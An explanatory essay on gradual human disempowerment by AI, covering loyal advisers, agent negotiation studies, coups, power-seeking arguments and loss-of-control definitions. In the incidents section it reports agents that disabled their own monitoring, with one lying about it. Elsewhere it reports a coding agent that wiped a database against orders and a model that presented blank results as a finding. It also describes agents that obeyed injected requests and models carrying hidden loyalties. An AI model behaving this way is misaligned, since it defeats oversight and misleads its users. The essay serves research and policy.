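Advice also works badly for problems that almost everyone has to solve together. If half of the relevant officials let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

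The sharpest disagreement is about how much a company loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose two companies start out equal. Swift lets AI decide everything, while Steady keeps its human owners in control. If this shrinks Steady by 10% once, it will always be 90% as large as Swift. If it shrinks Steady by 2% relative to Swift every year, Steady will be 36% as large after 50 years and 13% as large after a century.

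People who trust in loyal advisers expect something like the one-off cost. That seems reasonable for the expense of making an AI system trustworthy, but less so for human approval of decisions, since AI will probably keep getting faster and people will not. Steady's owners could avoid the yearly cost by letting their AI decide for them and stepping in only when they disliked the results, but their control would then depend on an AI whose loyalty they could not easily check.

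### Companies and governments would have AI too

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) accepts that personal AI representatives would help. He and his coauthors recommended them in their original paper, and he notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers them one of the best approaches. But individuals would not be the only ones with AI representatives.

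In an illustrative example, Kulveit supposes that individuals now hold 60% of the world's agency, roughly its capacity to pursue goals, while companies and states hold 20% each. If AI then made individuals ten times as effective, and companies and states a hundred times, individuals could do far more than before, but their share of the total would fall to 13%.

Companies and states might gain more because they can pay for stronger models and more computing power. A large company can already hire better lawyers than someone who sues it, but because those lawyers are human, a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects this to become less likely when the opponent relies on a cheap model and the company uses the best one available.

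Kulveit also thinks that companies have more to gain than individuals from switching to AI. A human brain is good at running one person, but a company has to spread its thinking over thousands of brains and loses information and time doing so. AI could remove much of that loss, so he bets that it would be easier to "upload Google" than to upload an individual.

Giving both sides equally capable models would not remove the imbalance. A landlord's thousand agents can share all their information and pursue one goal, while a thousand tenants' agents have to reconcile tenants who want lower rents with tenants who want a new roof. *Agentic Inequality* also treats the number of agents as a form of inequality separate from their quality. Some evidence suggests that the landlord would have an advantage with today's agents. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic,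 the developer of the Claude models, reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and answers. They have trouble when they interact over time as peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Companies can organise their agents as tools, whereas citizens' agents would have to deal with one another as peers. Better training could narrow this gap.

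A defender of loyal AI advisers can answer that shareholders own companies, and could replace the managers if their AIs told them a company no longer served them. Kulveit and others who share his concern doubt that people at the top of institutions have that much freedom to act. A prime minister, for example, stays in office by satisfying a party, civil servants and investors, and may come to want what those people want. The defender seems right about many shareholders, since companies pay their owners fairly reliably. That is less reassuring for most people, who own few shares or none.

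Kulveit concludes that personal AI is not enough and that people also need something like a state designed to strengthen its citizens. He admits that it is unclear how bargaining between unequal AIs would turn out. There is no good theory of it, and his research group had to cut back its experiments for lack of money, though other researchers have run some.

### What do people get when their agents are unequal?

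In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. The researchers compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. When a weak model sold to the strong DeepSeek-R1, it received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 got from a copy of itself. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. A household that paid 2% more for everything would lose about a week's spending every year. One of the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B, also went over its buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases.

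This was a simulation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an agent with a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

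The table shows what people gained from having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference with the stronger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
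| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly 13% of that to a seller and 12% to a buyer. In one run, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

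People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey is too small to show that nobody noticed, and the split does lean towards Opus. But these participants saw the results of all four runs side by side. An ordinary customer would see one deal and have nothing to compare it with, and someone who doesn't know she is losing has little reason to look for a better agent.

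In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices traded books through agents. Researchers reran each market dozens of times, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

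However, a stronger model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand for a product bargained with a less informed seller over quantity and payment. Stronger models did better than weaker ones from the same developer. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, for example, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains from the trade, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across developers. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other developers' flagships.

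What the prompts told the agents about the cost of delay had the largest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A company that can easily wait might therefore get a better deal than an individual who can't, even if both use the same model. Liang and Xu also found that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A minimum standard for agents might therefore prevent the worst losses without making bargains equal.

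*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with AI that could suggest moves, comment on a player's own proposals or take over the player's turn. Groups earned significantly more only when they could hand over their turns. The AI's offers also raised the earnings of players who were not using it by 21.6%. The experiment shows that a capable agent can benefit the people it bargains with, but it did not test unequal agents, because everyone in a group had access to the same AI.

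The study is less encouraging about advice. Participants liked suggestions best (44% preferred them, while 19% preferred handing over the decision), but they often changed or ignored good ones. The extra earnings came from people handing over the decision. This hardly matters in a game with chips, but in an economy it is the kind of handover that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

All of these experiments are about trade, where a bad price costs the loser money. A defeat in court or in parliament can also change the rules for the next dispute, and none of the experiments tested that. Personal agents could also reduce some inequalities. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through better agents, but it also describes clear potential for agents to reduce the power that online platforms have over their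 users.

#### Are the agents loyal?

An agent can fail its user without having any aim of its own. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models that anyone can download in simulated disputes over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits. An agent succeeded only if it reached the right outcome without going below its user's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of cases. A simple rule-based program, written with some knowledge of how the test worked, succeeded in 92%.

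In 48% of the agreements the models reached, the agent broke at least one of these duties. The agent often told the other side the worst terms its user would accept. When Liu made the rule-based program disclose this limit in a single sentence, its user lost the entire gain from bargaining. Some models also obeyed instructions the other side slipped into its messages, such as a request for a passport number as part of a fake compliance check.

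Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and the simulated opponents exploited disclosures more aggressively than current AI negotiators do. These results therefore probably understate what the best agents can do. The results are more relevant to people who would have to rely on small, cheap models.

### Could a loyal AI change what its user wants?

Two years before "Gradual Disempowerment", Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI that does what people intend tends to reduce their agency, meaning their power to control their present and future goals. They start from the fact that intentions have causes. Alignment researchers often treat a person's intention as given and study how to make the AI match it. But an AI that someone talks to every day also influences what she intends. It can close the gap between what she wants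 and what she gets by changing either one, and changing what she wants may be easier.

In a hypothetical case, a woman with varied tastes asks an AI to choose her films. It picks thrillers slightly too often, she gets used to them, and it learns from her choices that she likes thrillers. After a few years she wants little else, even though the AI has never lied to her or disobeyed her and she is satisfied every evening.

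Mitelut and colleagues simulated simple learners who received recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI. Small random biases could grow, and the AI could drastically change the learners' goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They proposed that designers make preserving agency a separate goal and suggested fixed limits on how far AI may influence people's values.

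Simulated learners are much simpler than people, who have friends, get bored and change their minds for reasons of their own. The proposed limits are also a problem, because a good teacher changes what students want and an adviser who never changed anyone's mind would be useless. Mitelut and colleagues left the question of which kinds of influence reduce agency to future research. Still, their argument exposes a gap in the case for loyal advisers. If AI helps form people's wishes, getting what they wish for is weak evidence that they are in control. Kulveit similarly objects that purely economic remedies ignore where preferences come from.

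Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI agent with a correct goal of promoting human welfare may have reason to weaken people's power to overrule it if it treats that goal as settled.

### Whom would the AI serve?

The company that trains a personal AI also writes its rules and can change or withdraw it. Commercial assistants generally put their developer's rules ahead of their user's instructions. There are good reasons for this, since a completely loyal AI would help a user poison someone. But whoever sets the rules gains some influence over every user's AI representative at once. Suppose a citizen asks her AI how to stop her government from sidelining its people. The AI might tell her that only drastic reform would work, then refuse to help her organise an illegal strike because its rules forbid it to assist with lawbreaking.

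In *What Success Might Look Like*, an optimistic sketch of a world with superintelligent AI, an international institution under human leadership sets limits. The sketch follows Alice, who runs an AI company whose research she can't understand. Her assistant, a copy of the company's AI, spends the night working out how to explain the research in terms of its effects on things she does understand. Alice judges the results much as a customer judges a product she couldn't build.

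This adviser is about as loyal and capable as one could be, but it is still not enough on its own. People can adapt their AIs only within the institution's laws, and people higher in the human chain of command have more say over how AI behaves. The system also depends on people like Alice working hard at their jobs. If they all stopped trying, it would eventually fail, though that might take a very long time.

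### Rule by a few people

If AI systems serve whoever controls them, the more likely outcome may be that a few people rule everyone else, not that humanity loses power to AI. Many people who think loyal AI advisers would keep humans in power accept this. They expect the leaders of governments and AI companies to ask AI how to protect their own power, and to get excellent advice.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how that could happen. A head of state could use AI systems loyal to him personally to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help him seize power. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. A small group could gain exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or weapons design.

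Obedient AI offers no protection against a coup of this kind and may even make it possible, which is a serious problem for the original objection. The better AI systems follow their users' instructions, the more the outcome depends on who those users are and whether anyone else can stop them.

Rule by a few differs from the disempowerment of everyone in its causes and in what could prevent it. A coup has plotters, so it makes sense to inspect models for hidden loyalties, require military AI to obey the law and keep any one group from having sole access to the strongest systems. These measures would do little to stop disempowerment that nobody intends. The results also differ, because a dictator could restore elections, whereas if all of humanity had lost its influence, no human would have power to give back. For most people, though, daily life might be much the same either way.

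Both dangers grow when those in power stop needing other people's work and cooperation. They can also be hard to tell apart. A founder might automate her company to avoid bankruptcy, outlast her competitors and end up in control of an entire industry without having planned to seize it.

Over the next few decades, the argument that a few people will rule seems stronger than the argument that everyone will be disempowered, because powerful people have the motive and the means to protect themselves. It is less clear that they would stay in charge over a longer period. Rival rulers would be under the same competitive pressure as companies to let AI make their decisions. If a dictator's AI ran the army, the police and the budget, and he was afraid to overrule it because he might fall behind his rivals, he might eventually have little more influence than his subjects.

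## How does research on loss of control treat gradual scenarios?

Most research on loss of control starts from AI systems that pursue power against people's wishes, rather than obedient systems that rulers are afraid to overrule. Researchers in this field took up gradual disempowerment late, and it does not fit their definitions well. This matters in practice because a government that watches only for disobedient AI could miss the influence its people lose to obedient AI.

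### The power-seeking argument

The classic argument for expecting AI to take power starts from "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI system with the goal of curing a disease or making paperclips will do better with more money and computing power, and will achieve nothing once it is switched off. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems are malicious or seek power for its own sake. The best-known early versions come from Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012.

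Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the worry into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use these systems.
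3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. The problem will grow until it has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

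Carlsmith's premises don't require a sudden takeover. He was less concerned than some earlier writers with a single system that races ahead of everyone, and many systems together could cause the disempowerment in his fifth premise. His scenario differs from gradual disempowerment mainly in its fourth premise, that AI systems seek power because something is wrong with their goals. He was writing about disempowerment "imposed on us by artificial systems we've lost control over".

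### Would AI agents seek power by default?

The third and fourth premises depend heavily on instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests that idea with decision theory. He imagines an agent whose goals nobody knows, and represents this ignorance by assigning random values to the possible outcomes, without favouring any in advance. The agent chooses the option with the best expected result. It has more power in one position than in another if the first lets it bring about a wider range of outcomes or probabilities.

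Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. In a narrow position the agent can bring about A or B, and in a wide position it can bring about any of the three. If it likes C best, which has a one-in-three chance, it chooses the wide position. Otherwise both positions are equally good, and it can choose between them with a coin toss. It therefore chooses the wide position two times out of three (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3).

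Tarsney shows that practically every agent will choose a position that expands its options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. He applies similar reasoning to survival. An agent that stays switched on can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened without it, but it can also do other things.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which make it much harder to predict what an agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His proof uses a choice like the following, with ten possible outcomes. A "shield" lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the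 rest will take the shield. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the boost, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Without knowing what the agent wants, we can't say which option gives it more power.

An agent's behavior becomes easier to predict again if it has a good chance of almost complete control, because such power is attractive whatever its goals, unless the downsides of seeking it are very large or the agent's prospects are already excellent. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI will do in a world with many competing parties, where bids for power are risky. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world of rival companies and states, so the power-seeking argument is weakest in the setting where their argument applies.

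Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of instrumental convergence have shown much less than they need to. Power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and a catastrophe would require the agent to pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

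Supporters reply that training often gives AI the wrong goals, and Thorstad agrees. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would become catastrophic in systems that understand human morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do that, and it rejected the idea for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model can describe the right action without taking it.

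His reply to the mathematical version of the argument is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that move between states and collect rewards. An agent that enters the "off" state can never leave it, whereas other moves keep more states within reach, so the agent does better by staying on under most ways of assigning the rewards.

Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there, which would give developers an easy way to retire a dangerous AI. A sensible agent might instead treat the different ways of counting sheep as much the same. In that case, the number of available states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the theorem is little help in predicting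 whether it would resist shutdown.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking. Tarsney concludes that those arguments contain some truth but don't settle how real agents will behave. Neither philosopher shows that AI agents will be safe. On both accounts, much depends on the goals that training produces, which nobody can work out from the concept of power alone.

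### When would AI's gain be people's loss?

Even if AI systems gained a lot of power, people might keep theirs. Tarsney gives the example of friends who order a pizza together and would each politely accept anyone else's suggestion. Each friend therefore has complete power over the toppings. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and stop accepting each other's suggestions.

Bales argues that AI systems gaining power doesn't necessarily mean that people will lose it. He distinguishes power-to from power-over. Only a gain in power-over always means that someone else loses power, and AI systems would seek power-to.

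The argument can be repaired, but each repair needs further assumptions. AI systems might want power over people in order to use their labour or stop them from interfering. That requires what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", in which AI is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their work or fear from their resistance. A far more capable system might have no reason to seek this power. Force would also have to serve AI better than trade, whereas countries often find it cheaper and less dangerous to buy one another's goods than to seize them by invasion.

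AI could also deprive people of scarce resources without controlling them. This risk depends largely on how far its goals extend. A system that has one minute to advise on a single share purchase needs few resources, but one that must make as much money as possible can always use more. Bales calls the loss of people's ability to build decent lives "incapacitation". A milder possibility is that people keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, leaving people with no say over most of civilisation.

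Bales ends with ten claims that matter to whether a takeover would radically disempower humanity:

- **AI's goals:** some systems will have goals, some of these goals will be far-reaching, people will lack enough control over them, and they will reward the pursuit of power.
- **AI's strength:** some of these systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
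- **The circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI will seek power where its gains cost people theirs.

The conclusion doesn't need all ten, but Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative and is sceptical of takeover himself.

Gradual disempowerment depends on fewer of these claims. It requires capable AI and people who willingly hand over power, but not far-reaching goals, a Goldilocks zone or force. Bales sets the gradual route aside, although he remarks that many systems with modest needs could together leave people short of resources, much as a plague of locusts strips an area bare. Needing fewer of these claims doesn't make the gradual scenario more likely overall, because it has demanding assumptions of its own, such as that competition will defeat attempts to keep people involved.

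### Where does slow loss fit?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a wide-ranging review of evidence for policymakers, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording makes it clearer that a loss of control can count even if people could reverse it at enormous cost.

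A footnote in the 2026 edition distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by disabling monitoring or concealing what they do. In passive loss, society adopts AI so widely, and relies on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that human control weakens. Passive loss is close to gradual disempowerment, but the report's section on loss of control covers only active loss.

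Bengio and colleagues mention similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals' skills, trust in AI advice and attachment to AI companions. They write that these effects on individuals could add up across economic and political systems and eventually cross a threshold. They call this possibility "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods to detect it.

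The main definition doesn't fit passive loss of control well. If every AI system obeys some company or ministry, no system is outside anyone's control, yet most people might have little say over the combined result. Bengio and colleagues also give three conditions for loss of control: AI has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them in ways that undermine control, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require the second condition.

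The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly in one respect, because it includes losses that aren't permanent. The definition covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include gradual disempowerment. But the definition of loss of control only concerns control of a model, so a ministry that could switch off any of its models would still be in control, even if it could no longer do its work without them.

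Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that even a simple case could count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not under the 2025 safety report's. In their example, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. The EU's definition arguably applies because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the safety report's does not because people easily regained control.

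Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. They sorted the scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm would be to stop, using economic damage as a proxy for both. The mildest category, "deviation", covers damage up to about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

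They left human disempowerment out because it was too uncertain for this method. That is understandable, but a scale based on economic damage might miss it anyway. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, output keeps growing while wages collapse. Emergency planning can also miss gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an incident to respond to. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer safety report's definition because that definition covers only catastrophic cases that need an urgent response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) does include gradual disempowerment among the military risks that arms control might address.

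In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives more attention to slow processes. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a sudden event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes permanent collapse. In her scenario for 2040, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, hackers break in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any of these problems alone, but together they leave it unable to absorb another shock.

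Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both develop slowly and have no single culprit, but they end differently. In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, society becomes fragile because things keep going wrong, and then it collapses. A gradually disempowered society could be rich and stable, with AI that works extremely well.

| Account | Speed | Does AI intend the outcome? | Do people consent? | Can people reverse it? |
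|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's power-seeking argument | Fast or slow | It seeks power as a means to other goals | They choose to use AI, but not to lose power | No |
| Decisive risk | Sudden | Usually, as a means to other goals | No | No |
| Accumulative risk | Slow, then a sudden collapse | Not necessarily | To many of the systems, but not to the collapse | Partly, until the collapse |
| Active loss of control | Varies | Usually, though a person may have ordered it | Generally not | At extreme cost, if at all |
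| Passive loss of control | Probably slow | No | Largely, through adoption | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Fast or slow | Not necessarily | Not specified | Sometimes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow | No | To most steps, but perhaps not to the result | Less and less, and eventually not at all |

Consent is the least clear of these comparisons. A patient who accepts an AI diagnosis and a firm that automates its accounts have each agreed to that use of AI, but not to humanity losing its influence. People who reject the term "loss of control" for a voluntary handover are right that each step is voluntary, but the steps together may still amount to a loss of control.

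The accounts also lead us to expect different evidence. If AI systems tend to seek power, some should resist shutdown, hide their abilities or acquire resources without being asked. A lack of such behaviour would be only partly reassuring, because a capable system might conceal it. A decisive catastrophe could come with little other warning. On the accumulative path, disruptions involving AI should spread further and take longer to repair.

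Based on the EU's definition, developers can directly test whether people can still correct or stop a given model. A model could pass that test every time under passive loss of control or gradual disempowerment. The signs would be that people overrule AI less often, understand fewer of the decisions they approve and find it harder to manage without AI, even as the services they receive improve.

### What do OpenAI's incidents add?

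In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its own agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) put the number at 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

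These cases are evidence about active loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could still write that researchers had seen AI systems undermine control only in rudimentary forms and in specific laboratory settings. OpenAI's agents interfered with oversight during routine work. This also weakens the reassurance that Thorstad draws from a chatbot's good answers to moral questions.

The incidents do not show that agents seek lasting power over people. OpenAI suggested that the agents that weakened its monitoring might merely have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Removing an obstacle to finish a task is instrumentally useful behaviour, consistent with the classic argument, but on a very small scale. The published cases also can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour without knowing how many tasks the agents completed and how many incidents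 went unnoticed.

These incidents are even weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which needs no misbehaviour. If OpenAI fixed every fault tomorrow and its agents behaved perfectly for ten years, the risk of active loss of control would probably fall, but companies and ministries would also have better reasons to let agents take over more of their work. Incidents may even slow that process, because hospital managers who read about rogue agents are more likely to keep their staff.

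However, gradual handovers could make active loss more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explain that the harm a system could do depends on how critical its setting is, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. A long series of sensible decisions to delegate can increase all three. If a system later turned out to have harmful goals, it would already hold much of the power that Carlsmith expects such a system to seek.

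### How likely is loss of control?

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all six of his premises would come true by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%. He described the original figure as subjective and highly unstable. It is unstable because a modest change in the probability of each premise can double the total. If each premise has a 61% chance, given the ones before it, the total is about 5%. If each has a 68% chance, the total is about 10%.

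The figure covers only existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. It excludes coups by people who control obedient AI and futures in which people willingly hand over power and cannot get it back. It is therefore not an estimate of gradual disempowerment, and extending the date would not make it one.

Other researchers give no probability for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a threat of this kind indefinitely. By "threat" they mean a danger that people might still contain, so they are not predicting catastrophe.

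A comparable estimate for gradual disempowerment would need a date and a threshold that specifies how much influence people would have to lose and what would show that they could no longer regain it. Carlsmith's fourth premise includes a rough dollar figure for damage, but influence has no such unit, so two forecasters who both said "10%" might be thinking of very different futures.

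## Is human influence already shrinking?

No single statistic can show whether people are losing influence. Researchers have compared AI's abilities with people's, recorded what people hand over to AI, and looked for changes in people's judgment. They know much less about whether people are losing influence over institutions, which is the loss that gradual disempowerment refers to.

AI can outperform people, and people can come to rely on it, without losing their influence. Suppose a town buys software that predicts traffic better than its engineers do. The council might never use it, or might use it every week and still understand its own road plans. Even if councillors stopped checking the plans, they might drop the software a month later because residents complained. The residents would have lost influence only if their complaints no longer changed anything.

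### How does AI compare with people?

Forecasting is a good test of capability because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly matched ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead in each contest:

| Contest | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
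|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the true outcome a 61% chance scores about 20 points more than one who gives it 50%. A forecaster who gives it 50.1% leads by about 0.26 points. The lead in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap also closed abruptly. It had grown in the first half of 2025, so as of that July the contests showed no sign that the bots were catching up.

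The best people still outperform the best individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But the superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating their results. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It hasn't found AI equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that an AI system that follows prediction markets will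 overreact to news whenever the markets do. If so, part of such a system's accuracy comes from the people who trade in those markets.

AI does worse on work that has no single right answer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and none of the work was good enough for Epoch to accept without revision. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blank results as a key finding about the models.

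In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

None of these results shows that people have less influence, since a better forecaster only makes a minister better informed. But people are more likely to delegate work to AI that can do it well. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Its staff lose no say over the result as long as they choose what to publish.

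### What do people delegate?

The most detailed evidence about delegation comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two coauthors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

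By this definition, delegation isn't disempowering in itself. A sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still live by her values. Deferring to a doctor isn't disempowering either, if the doctor does what the patient would want. But the definition leaves out rights and resources. A prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values, even though he has little power in the usual sense.

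Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated three kinds of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI flatters the user or leaves a small error uncorrected | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
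| Distorted value judgments | The user occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user seeks advice on minor decisions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The filter also removed just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

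Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

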